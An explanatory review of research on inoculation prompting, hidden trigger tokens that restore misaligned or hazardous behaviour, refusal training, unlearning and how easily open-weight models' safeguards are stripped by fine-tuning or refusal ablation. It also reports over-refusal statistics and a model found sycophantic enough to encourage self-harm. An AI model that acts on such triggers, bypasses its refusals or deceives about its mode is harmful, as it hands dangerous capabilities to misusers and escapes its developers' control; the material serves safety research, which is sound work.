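The most effective word completely undid the protection against risky advice. Before it was trained on harmful advice, the model did not respond to any of these prompts with harmful behaviour, with rates of 0.00 for risky advice and 0.02 for broader misalignment. Removing the token from users' input would not stop someone who could write a system prompt from using one of these words. The researchers did not test the words in users' messages.

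The harmful behaviour also leaked in a version of the experiment that used reinforcement learning, even though the model was learning from its own answers. Telling the model that it was not in the special mode, or replacing the token with English synonyms, often still produced misaligned behaviour. The strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. In one setting, the model was rewarded both for dangerous advice and for following precise formatting instructions. Afterwards, it was more misaligned when a question came with such instructions, so they had become a second, unintended trigger.

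The benefit did not carry over reliably to other model sizes. The method had no consistent effect on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. In a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced broader misalignment but had little effect on risky advice. O'Brien and colleagues had tuned their settings on the 120-billion-parameter model, so the weaker results may reflect poor settings more than size. In a separate series of runs, risky advice was lowest, at 0.26, with 300 million tokens of documents and rose to 0.38 with 1.8 billion. The researchers suspect that a model trained on too many descriptions of misbehaviour learns the misbehaviour better than the rule that restricts it.

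### Predicting which prompts will be triggers

A developer can't try every possible prompt, so it would help to predict which ones are likely to bring the behaviour back. Prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt are obvious candidates, but resemblance doesn't explain why a prompt with the opposite meaning can also work. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) examined the model's hidden states instead.

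They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on five sets of harmful advice under a malicious system prompt. With no system prompt, the smaller model was misaligned in only 1.2% of answers on average. With the inoculation prompt, the rate was 48.1%. They then measured the rate under many other system prompts and recorded the model's hidden state for each one. A hidden state is the list of activations at one layer, taken here just before the model starts its answer. The score for a system prompt *t* was

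similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

where *h* is the hidden state for a question under that prompt and *μ* is the average hidden state over the inoculated training examples. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A high score means that the prompt puts the model in a state like the one it was in during the harmful training.

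Prompts with higher scores tended to be stronger triggers. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. A standard measure of similarity between the prompts' texts gave correlations of only 0.67 and 0.51. The difference was greater in a harmless version, in which the models learned to write in capitals and in a foreign language and were inoculated against the capitals. The scores based on hidden states had correlations of 0.90 and 0.92 in this version, while text similarity had slightly negative ones.

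These correlations do not show that the hidden state causes the behaviour to return, because Kwon and colleagues did not change the hidden state directly to see whether the behaviour followed. They also chose the layer that gave the highest correlation, an advantage that the text measure did not have, and they wrote the list of prompts by hand. Both models belong to the same family. If the result holds more widely, a developer could use the score to decide which prompts to test first. The method needs access to the model's activations, so a user who can only type prompts could not use it to search for triggers.

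### How much any fixed prompt would do

Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, question whether inoculation works for the reason its inventors gave. A model that sees the same prompt in every training example may learn to show what it was taught only when that prompt is present. Any fixed prompt could have this effect, even one unrelated to the harmful behaviour. To the extent that this happens, an inoculation prompt acts as a control token, and the model retains the harmful behaviour.

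Riché and Warncke repeated experiments from the two papers that introduced inoculation, in seven settings. In several settings, irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about a planet, suppressed some of the learned traits. Fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed the useful trait along with the unwanted one. When Riché and Warncke replaced the fixed prompt with many rephrasings, the useful trait often returned, but usually some of the unwanted trait did too. The results come from single training runs of fairly weak models. They conclude that the fixed prompt explains part of the effect, that the size of this part varies greatly between settings, and that inoculation also has a real effect when it works well.

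Other experiments support this mixed conclusion. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.3% or less. Prompts that described the unwanted trait worked better than placebo prompts that did not. Some protection remained even when the test included the inoculation prompt, which would not happen if the model had merely tied the behaviour to the prompt.

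As a control, O'Brien and colleagues trained a model on the harmful advice with the same system prompts but without the special midtraining. It was no less misaligned than a model trained without the prompts. The prompts alone therefore gave no protection, but their wording varied, which should weaken the effect that Riché and Warncke describe. In a second control, O'Brien's team midtrained models on harmless documents, for example about an AI that relates everything to baking while in the special mode. These documents reduced risky advice by about 9 percentage points and broader misalignment by 13, compared with 32 and 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. Much of the protection against broader misalignment may come from learning that the token marks a separate context, whatever the documents say happens in it.

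Rephrasing the prompt does not reliably remove the trigger either. The requests for insecure code for teaching used many different wordings, but GPT-4.1 still learned to associate misbehaviour with the classroom setting. Reworded prompts still share a meaning, which can itself act as a cue.

### Training the trigger away

If a developer knows the inoculation prompt, further training can teach the model to behave well when that prompt is present. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, did this with a form of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way to two versions of a prompt. They collected 200 answers from an inoculated model without a system prompt, when it normally behaves well. They then fine-tuned the model to give those same answers when the inoculation prompt came before the questions. In one version, they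 first removed any answers that a judge considered misaligned, which left about 126.

Consistency training was tested on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. After inoculated training on dangerous sports advice, the three models showed almost no misalignment by default, but misalignment rates rose to between 28.9% and 40.4% when the inoculation prompt was restored. Consistency training reduced the rates under the restored prompt by 96% to 100% and left the default behaviour clean. Fine-tuning on 200 ordinary instructions reduced misalignment only partly, so the clean answers under the restored prompt had an effect beyond that of extra training. The results were similar for medical and financial advice.

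The repair also worked on prompts that the model had not seen in this training. Gautam and colleagues tried 17 such prompts, including paraphrases of the inoculation prompt and descriptions of characters who might give bad advice. For all three kinds of advice, misalignment was at most 4% under the paraphrases and character descriptions. The main exception was a general prompt that openly called for malice, which still produced noticeable misalignment after the medical and financial training, though the models may have been following the prompt's request.

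As a control, Gautam and colleagues trained some models under a neutral prompt that named only the subject, such as sports advice, and found a similar gap between behaviour with and without the prompt. This seems to support Riché and Warncke's view that a fixed prompt can become a trigger whatever it says, rather than Gautam and colleagues' conclusion that a description of the harmful trait creates the trigger.

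Developers can use consistency training without settling that dispute, but they must know at least one trigger. This is easy with inoculation, where the developer wrote the prompt, but much harder when the trigger is an unnoticed pattern in the data, like the code format in the mixing experiment. The method is also unsuitable for a model like Si and colleagues' switchable one, whose operator wants to keep the harmful mode for red-teaming. The operator would have to train the model to give clean answers under every prompt except the secret string, and Gautam and colleagues did not test whether a model can learn a boundary that precise.

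## Comparisons with refusal training and unlearning

Developers usually try to prevent hazardous answers through refusal training or unlearning. Neither method deliberately creates a label that brings the answers back. Lee and colleagues argue that both are too blunt, and that a model refuses more precisely if it has also learned the answers it must refuse. If they are right, a harmful mode has a benefit that developers must weigh against the risk of misuse.

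Even leading models refuse too broadly. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model refused questions in five of eight sets of medical and biological problems, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. In two of the sets, it disproportionately refused questions on basic science such as anatomy and physiology. Outside testers can't easily tell whether the model's training or a separate filter causes such refusals.

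### Refusing, answering wrongly and not knowing

A model that does not correctly answer a hazardous question may have refused, or it may have tried and got it wrong. A wrong answer may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that training has stopped it from expressing that knowledge. These differences matter for misuse, but a plain accuracy score does not distinguish between them.

The main test here is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Experts wrote its questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge to avoid publishing dangerous details. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) says that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but one with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

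Researchers often use MMLU to check what a model has kept. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced this multiple-choice test, which covers 57 subjects. Lee and colleagues use its questions on biology, virology, and subjects outside science and mathematics.

Each WMDP question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Refusals earn no credit. A model that doesn't know the answers would therefore score near 25%, while a score far below that usually means the model refused.

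Multiple-choice tests can also hide refusals. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave all 3,668 WMDP questions to two chat models, with and without the answer options. Without the options, Llama 3.1 8B refused about 10% of the time and Qwen3-8B about 1%. With the options and an instruction to reply with a single letter, they almost never refused, and they were about as accurate on the questions they had previously refused as on the others. For the questions Llama refused most often, the instruction to give a letter cut the probability of a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. A high WMDP score therefore shows that a model has the knowledge, but not that it would share it in conversation.

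A reply that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) graded refusal and harm separately for a 7-billion-parameter base model. When the model did not refuse an unsafe prompt, a classifier judged 62% of its replies harmful.

### How the standard methods work

Refusal training teaches a model to decline, but leaves its knowledge in the weights. Preference training uses pairs of replies, in which the preferred one declines and the rejected one answers. Let *r* be the probability of a reply under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

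loss = −(1/β) log σ(β log r(preferred) − β log r(rejected))

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Unlearning can use the rejected answers alone. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse to make those answers less likely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that this soon reduces a model to gibberish, because training keeps pushing at full strength after the model has forgotten the answer. Their method, NPO, drops the preferred reply from DPO and minimises

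loss = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

For each answer, NPO uses the same gradient as gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start, when *r* is 1, and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. If β is 0.5, the factor is only 0.18 for an answer that has become a hundred times less likely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested NPO by making models forget biographies of invented authors, which is a much narrower task than forgetting hazardous biology.

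Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), introduced in the WMDP paper by Li and colleagues, works on a model's activations instead of its answers. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes its two datasets, one to forget and one to retain. Training pushes the activations in a chosen direction on hazardous text and keeps them close to the original model's on harmless text. Li and colleagues argue that unlearning is safer than refusal training because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model no longer has, although someone with the weights may be able to restore it.

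### Token Inoculation step by step

Lee and colleagues call their method Token Inoculation. They applied it to chat models in four steps:

1. They built a hazard scale. From a collection of biology documents, they took 1,000 sentences containing terms for laboratory manipulation and 1,000 containing clinical terms. A sentence encoder turned each into a list of numbers, and the scale is the direction from the clinical average to the laboratory average. A sentence's score is the cosine between its own list and that direction.
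2. They continued pretraining on 5,000 of the biology documents and 10,000 general ones. In the biology documents, they put the token before every sentence that scored above 0.15, which was 40.5% of them.
3. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 hazardous multiple-choice questions, with the token just before the correct answer. They also included 500 of the same questions with a refusal and no token, and about 7,100 ordinary examples.
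4. They left the token out when using the model, so that it would refuse hazardous questions by default.

The scale is crude because it measures how much a sentence sounds like laboratory work rather than how dangerous it is. In one example document, the token precedes a sentence about which immune cells control a common virus. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the score is only a heuristic.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, averaged over three training runs. The overall score combines the loss of hazardous accuracy with the share of virology accuracy retained, and the best possible score is 1.

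| Method | Hazardous accuracy | General accuracy | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.2% | 79.7% | – |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 0.83 |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% | 0.42 |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 0.69 |
| DPO | 37.5% | 44.9% | 0.54 |
| NPO | 44.8% | 50.3% | 0.51 |

Plain refusal training suppressed hazardous answers most, but it also reduced general accuracy more than any other method except DPO. RMU came close to Token Inoculation on both measures, and its hazardous accuracy was near chance. The two differ more on virology, the harmless subject closest to the hazardous one. Token Inoculation kept about 90% of the starting model's virology accuracy, while RMU's overall score implies that it kept roughly two thirds.

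Token Inoculation also had the highest overall score on four other models, which had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The size of its lead over plain refusal training is uncertain. Refusal training's score on Qwen2.5-14B had a standard deviation of 0.35 across only three runs, and on Phi-4-14B the two methods scored 0.79 and 0.76. Lee and colleagues also applied the procedure to cybersecurity, where it again gave a better trade-off than the alternatives, but they added harmless security material to the training to limit excessive refusals.

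The general average also understates how much less useful the model becomes to biologists. In a separate test in chat format, accuracy on harmless biology fell from 89.6% to 66.4%, largely because the model refused a fifth of the questions. Accuracy on subjects outside science and mathematics rose from 79.4% to 89.2%.

The plain refusal model learned neither the hazardous answers nor the marks in the documents, so its results alone can't show which mattered. Lee and colleagues also trained a version with the answers but without the marks. It kept 50.4% accuracy on virology, slightly more than the full method's 48.2%, but its accuracy on hazardous questions fell only to 36.9%. Training on the answers confined the refusals more closely to hazardous questions but made them less effective at lowering hazardous accuracy, and adding the marks restored much of that effect.

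### Open-ended answers

In the open-ended version of the test, one language model graded the replies as correct, refused or wrong. That model and two others also checked the replies for actionable content, such as procedures, quantities or materials that could help someone produce a biological hazard. A reply counted as actionable if at least one of the three found any. Each method was run once.

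| Method | Hazardous: correct | Hazardous: refused | Hazardous: wrong | Hazardous: actionable | Virology: correct | Virology: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.7% | 0.5% | 56.7% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3% | 87.9% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| Plain refusal training | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 8.4% | 0.4% | 91.2% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
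| NPO | 2.5% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 16.9% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

This test separates outcomes that multiple choice combines. The unlearned models almost never refused and were usually wrong, but some of their wrong answers contained actionable material. For NPO, 2.5% of answers were correct, yet 16.9% were actionable. On the 142 most hazardous questions, the actionable share was about 39% for both RMU and NPO, 8.5% for Token Inoculation and 2.8% for plain refusal training.

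Unlearning may look worse on this measure than it is. The three models were not given the correct answers when they checked for actionable content, so they could have flagged a detailed procedure that would not work. Such a procedure might waste a misuser's time, though parts of it might be accurate.

By default, plain refusal training was the safest method here, producing about half as much actionable content as Token Inoculation, but it refused more harmless questions. Both models were right on about 42% of the virology questions they answered, so Token Inoculation scored higher on virology only because it answered more of them. It still refused nearly a third of the virology questions.

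The starting model refused almost none of the hazardous questions, so a harmful mode would add little for anyone who can already use that model.

### Does knowing the answers make refusals selective?

To measure how narrowly a model refuses, Lee and colleagues define

refusal selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

The score is 1 if the model refuses only hazardous questions, and 0 if it refuses hazardous and harmless questions equally often. In the open-ended results, with virology as the harmless subject, Token Inoculation scores 0.66 and plain refusal training scores 0.49.

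Their explanation is that a model trained on both the answer and the refusal learns to refuse based on the answer it would give, not the general subject of the question. They compared the models' activations just before each multiple-choice reply. On this measure, 43% of the virology questions fell in the region that contained most of the hazardous questions. The plain refusal model refused 97 of the 166 virology questions, and the Token Inoculation model refused 33. Even among questions at the same point on the main axis of difference, the Token Inoculation model refused hazardous ones far more often than harmless ones.

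A simpler possible explanation is that Token Inoculation adds 2,000 biology questions that the model answers, and this practice alone might discourage it from refusing everything about biology. To test whether knowledge matters, Lee and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed and randomised the share of correct answers across five levels, from 30% to 100%. They trained five models at each level and excluded one of the 25 under a rule that removed models that refused too few hazardous questions or too many virology questions.

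Models that had learned more correct answers gave more correct hazardous answers when they received the token. Among the remaining 24 models, those that were more accurate with the token tended to refuse more selectively (rank correlation 0.54, p < 0.01).

This supports the claim, but less directly than the randomised design might suggest, because the researchers randomised the share of correct answers, whereas the correlation uses the accuracy each model reached, which also depends on chance differences between runs. They report both correlations for a similar test with long written answers and 15 models, in which selectivity had a correlation of 0.68 with the accuracy reached and 0.52 with the assigned share (p = 0.045). The second correlation is better evidence of causation, but it is only just statistically significant. Wrong answers may also reduce selectivity in some other way, for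 example by teaching the model contradictory things about biology.

#### Other ways to make refusals more precise

Plain refusal training may lead models to refuse harmless requests partly because the refusals in the training data are badly written. In one experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers trained models on 256 harmful requests and added a refusal statement only to replies to requests containing a chosen word, such as "steal". The models then became less willing to answer harmless requests containing that word, but their response to other requests hardly changed. A developer might therefore make a model refuse more selectively by rewriting the refusals in its training data, without teaching it any harmful answers.

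Repetitive refusals in training data also complicate comparisons. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes refusal-trained control models that passed every safety test because they refused indiscriminately. Their training data contained either one or 154 distinct refusals, while another group's contained 1,000 distinct answers, so the effect of refusing was confounded with the effect of repetition. Lee and colleagues' open-ended test had the same kind of imbalance because its training data used five stock refusals. A model trained on varied, specific refusals would be a stronger baseline to compare with Token Inoculation.

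The order of training can matter too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to decline both unsafe requests and questions they did not know how to answer. Models that learned the safety refusals first lost much of their general ability, while models that learned them second kept that ability and still refused as intended.

A developer can also train on harmful answers without creating a label for them. Si and colleagues' comparison model used the harmful replies in preference training, only as examples to avoid. It had already benefited from them indirectly, because Qwen3-8B had written its constructive training replies alongside harmful replies and refusals. A version trained on constructive replies written on their own scored only 77.6, against 93.0. After preference training, the comparison model matched the switchable model on the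 English tests and scored 92.8 on the Chinese tests, against the switchable model's 95.0. The harmful mode therefore made the model little or no safer than a method that used the same harmful replies without creating a string that requests them.

### What the token brings back

Lee and colleagues also tested what happens when the token is present. Each cell in the table shows accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions, followed by the refusal rate.

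| Condition | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.2%, 0.0% | 69.8%, 2.0% | 75.8%, 0.0% |
| No token | 10.1%, 86.3% | 17.6%, 78.1% | 9.9%, 85.0% |
| User types the token | 8.2%, 88.8% | 0.0%, 99.9% | 3.5%, 94.9% |
| Software puts the token before the reply | 80.4%, 0.0% | 70.7%, 2.3% | 72.9%, 0.2% |

The model had learned to answer when the token came at the start of its own reply, and a user who typed the token at the end of a question did not get the same effect. Typing it there made Llama refuse almost everything, including 99.2% of questions outside science and mathematics. Qwen refused 97.3% of hazardous questions when the tokenizer broke the typed characters into ordinary fragments. These tests cover one simple attack, and Lee and colleagues do not report searching for other text that might imitate the token.

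Someone who controls the serving software can put the token in its intended place, which removes nearly all refusals and restores roughly the starting model's accuracy, because the model still has the knowledge. Even without the token, Qwen answered about 14% of the hazardous questions and got roughly three quarters of those right, close to the starting model's accuracy.

The token therefore gives such a person no more knowledge than the starting model has, but it makes that knowledge easy to reach in a deployed model that otherwise refuses. Li and colleagues suggest offering an unlearned model to the public and an unrestricted one to approved researchers. With Token Inoculation, a provider could serve both groups from one model, but an intruder who gained control of the software could switch the public service to its harmful mode.

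Lee and colleagues say that an open-weight release would also need defences that act on the weights, because their threat model excludes people who have the weights.

### Whether refusals survive later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, as Maini and colleagues found with school mathematics. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports the same effect in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, although training on harmful examples weakened refusals more.

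In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trace part of this weakness to stock refusals. When they trained a model to give one fixed refusal to every harmful request, it learned the sentence within about 100 steps, as quickly as it learned an unrelated fixed sentence. They suggest that the model acquires a narrow habit that later training easily overwrites. As an alternative, they trained models on replies that explain why the particular request is harmful.

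They then continued training on harmless data. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate of harmful replies rose from 49% to 75% after fixed refusals and from 29% to 59% after specific ones. On Mistral 7B, it rose from 24% to 87% and from 11% to 70%. The specific refusals gave lower rates both before and after the extra training, but most of their protection still disappeared. On Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between the two methods shrank from 20 percentage points to 16, so the benefit of specific refusals there came from a lower starting rate and not from slower forgetting.

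A model can also comply with a harmful request even when its activations distinguish that request from harmless ones. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful examples each, after which attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time. Simple classifiers could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly using the models' activations. In a related test, a model had at least a 90% probability of starting its response with a refusal for 32 requests, but it went on to produce harmful content for 22 of them.

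Their remedy mixes refusals into the harmful training. The provider keeps eight trusted safety examples and uses them throughout training to keep the model's first word close to the original model's choice and to train it on the complete refusal. This reduced the average attack success rate by 72 percentage points, and the models refused only 2.73% of harmless requests in a standard test. A provider can therefore preserve refusals during harmful fine-tuning without labelling the harmful examples, at least when it controls the training.

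Token Inoculation adds a label to this kind of mixture, much like the remedy Wichers and colleagues proposed for inoculated models. Lee and colleagues' results show that a model can learn to give labelled harmful answers and still refuse when the label is absent.

Lee and colleagues gave their open-ended models another round of refusal training on jailbreak prompts, but this did not remove the harmful mode. Without the token, accuracy on hazardous questions fell to 1.3% for the Token Inoculation model and 0.6% for the plain refusal model. With the token in its intended place, the Token Inoculation model still answered 43.6% correctly, about as many as the starting model. The plain refusal model answered 0.5% correctly, since it had never learned to respond to the token. It may still have the knowledge, but someone trying to misuse it would need another way to get it out.

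Lee and colleagues do not report the opposite test, fine-tuning a Token Inoculation model on harmless data. If its refusals fade as they do in other models, some of the hazardous answers it has learned could reappear without the token.

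## Tests and observations of models whose weights are public

Conditional training keeps a model's output clean mainly when a responsible operator controls how the model runs. The operator adds Korbak and colleagues' good marker, Prabhumoye and colleagues' non-toxic label and Si and colleagues' secret strings to the prompt, so anyone running a downloaded copy can omit them or choose different ones. That person can also replace Maini and colleagues' Safe Beam Search with ordinary sampling and put Lee and colleagues' hidden token where the provider would not have allowed it. They can switch off steering too, and attacks on Li and colleagues' toxic-data model succeeded about twice as often without it.

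Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can also trivially disable the filters that screen requests and replies, and that no central provider can monitor how people use a downloaded model. Nor can the developer withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. The company can't do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Unexpected triggers are therefore a bigger problem in open models. If a harmless-looking phrase brings back an inoculated model's misbehaviour, the developer can correct a hosted model but not downloaded copies.

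Behaviors trained into the weights, such as refusals or a well-behaved default, last only until someone trains the model further. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious.

### The dispute over marginal risk

One view is that developers shouldn't publish a model with a built-in harmful mode, because the mode saves work for people who want to misuse the model. Si and colleagues acted on this view when they left the unfiltered mode out of the model they released. The argument applies most strongly to misusers who can run a downloaded model but have never trained one. They would need only the label to get harmful output, and that output would be as fluent as the developer could make it.

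The opposing view is that the marginal risk is small, because anyone can already easily remove the safeguards of an ordinary open model. Eshraghi and colleagues make a similar point, saying that the risk of someone steering towards toxicity applies to all activation steering. On this view, withholding a model with a harmful mode protects few people and deprives developers and researchers of a useful control.

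Both sides are making a claim about costs. Let *C* be the cost of getting a certain harmful output from an ordinary model, and *C*ₗ the cost of getting it from a comparable model with a harmful label. Cost here includes skill and time as well as money. Then

work saved by the label = C − Cₗ

Since *C*ₗ can't be negative, the label can save at most *C*. If safeguards on the ordinary model take little work to remove, the second view is right, however convenient the label is. The label could save a lot of work if the harmful output is hard to get from the ordinary model.

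### What it costs to remove refusals

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured what happens to open chat models when someone removes their safeguards. They multiplied two quantities to estimate how dangerous a model is:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions that the model answers correctly. The researchers took the answer letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, so refusals did not affect accuracy. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model complies with, as judged by the StrongREJECT evaluator. The researchers used a language model to write these requests, 283 about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyber attacks. The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability before and after the safeguards are removed.

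They removed safeguards mainly by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant replies, or by refusal ablation, which edits the weights to suppress the model's internal signal for refusing and needs no training. The table gives the biology results for some of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance, original | Compliance, harmful fine-tuning | Compliance, refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
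| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 43% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84% | 21% | 92% | 98% |

Neither method changed these six models' accuracy on the biology questions by more than one percentage point. The refusals had limited the models' output without reducing their knowledge. The effective dangerous capability of Llama 3.1 405B rose from 0.03 to 0.68 after harmful fine-tuning.

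Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards by accident. The researchers fine-tuned the same models on small sets of entirely safe replies, many of them refusals. Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from 0% to 74% after training on 50 such examples, and to 86% after training on 1,000.

Harmful fine-tuning lowered the quality score of Llama 3.1 8B on harmless trivia questions from 93% to 70%, while refusal ablation lowered it only to 92%. A supporter of the first view could therefore object that fine-tuning damages a model in a way that a built-in label does not, but this objection has little force against refusal ablation.

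Dombrowski and colleagues found that the safety gap widens as models get larger, but the reason seems to differ between the two families. The original Llama models mostly refused at every size, so the gap grew mainly because larger models have more knowledge and complied more after tampering. Among the Qwen models, much of the growth came because the larger originals refused more often. Qwen2.5 1.5B complied with 75% of the biology requests before tampering, so it had few refusals to remove.

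The capability estimate is only a proxy, because a model that does well on WMDP may do worse on a truly dangerous request. The study also covers only two families of models with ordinary safeguards, and leaves out any designed to resist tampering. Fine-tuning can also take substantial effort. The toolkit could not handle the 405-billion-parameter model on a machine with eight data-centre processors, so the researchers had to write a separate procedure to fine-tune it.

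But a misuser may not need to do any of this work. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Downloading one of these is probably about as easy as finding and using a harmful label. There is also evidence that misusers use modified models. The same review reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

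For a chat model that already has the relevant knowledge, then, *C* is low and the second view has more support. The deliberate harmful modes don't seem to offer anything that tampering can't. Si and colleagues' unfiltered string produced unsafe replies to 65% to 87% of harmful requests, depending on the test, while refusal ablation made Qwen2.5 7B comply with 99% of the biology requests. The models, requests and judges differ too much for a precise comparison, but these results show no advantage for the string.

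#### The missing comparison

A direct test would measure both *C* and *C*ₗ. Researchers would train two models on the same text, one with labels and one without, and give both the same refusal training. They would then record how many attempts, examples or hours of computing it takes to bring each model to the same level of harmful output. They would need to run the test with and without the harmful label, because conditional training might also make a model easier or harder to tamper with when nobody uses the label.

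Dombrowski and colleagues did not include a conditionally trained model, so their results estimate only *C*. Maini and colleagues' mathematics fine-tuning experiment comes closer because it compared models with and without a harmfulness tag. However, it measured accidental loss of refusals, and the tag was used to the operator's benefit. A misuser would instead use the tag to elicit harmful output and choose training data for that purpose.

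### Leaving hazardous text out of pretraining

The cost *C* may be much higher if the ordinary model never learned the hazardous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to dangerous biology.

Filtering had up to two stages. A blocklist flagged documents that contained at least two terms associated with hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in the final part. The weaker filter did the same in the main part, but in the final part a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless, so only 5.0% of the documents were removed. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

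Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, well above chance, so the researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and the model with the weaker filter scored 33.9%. When the researchers scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering barely changed the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the unfiltered model scored 45.7% and the filtered one 44.7%.

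The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens of papers related to hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Further training can usually undo those safeguards within several hundred steps. One such safeguard is circuit breaking, which trains a model so that hazardous text no longer produces its usual activations. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology.

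Even this attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. They expect obtaining the training text to be the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. An attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble dangerous text, although nobody knows how much of it would be enough.

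Someone who already has the dangerous documents can show them to the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood further training when the abstract was also in the prompt. The researchers note that a model probably adds little in such cases, because the user could have looked up the information directly.

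For hazardous knowledge, these results support the first view. A developer who labels dangerous biology instead of removing it gives up the resistance that filtering provides. Anyone with a leaked or published label could then immediately get answers that would otherwise require expert data and further training.

The risk from a harmful mode also depends on which other models people can download. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% on the full set of biology questions, against 52.8% for O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model. A harmful mode in a new model adds little risk if a misuser can get the same answers from another open model, and more if the new model is the first public one with that knowledge.

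### Why filtering does less against toxicity

Filtering training data gives much weaker protection against rudeness or a willingness to help with crime. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on ordinary web text and one on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant, on average, to up to 1,218 steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples. It was substantially more vulnerable than the unfiltered model to prompts containing several examples of harmful compliance.

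O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how precise the behaviour has to be. Answering a question about a virus takes particular facts, which come from a small part of the training text. Insulting someone or trying to help takes no special knowledge, so a model can relearn either behaviour from a few examples. The researchers see this as a limit on the argument that bad data can make models better. Even if exposure to toxic text helps a model avoid toxicity, exposure to weapons research may not help it avoid giving dangerous answers.

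Casper and colleagues find a similar pattern in the wider literature. Filtering whole scientific fields out of training data seems to produce durable safeguards, while filtering for toxicity, compliance or narrow scientific topics does not. They also cite a test on gpt-oss in which one form of filtering for hazardous material was ineffective, so whether filtering out knowledge works seems to depend on how developers do it.

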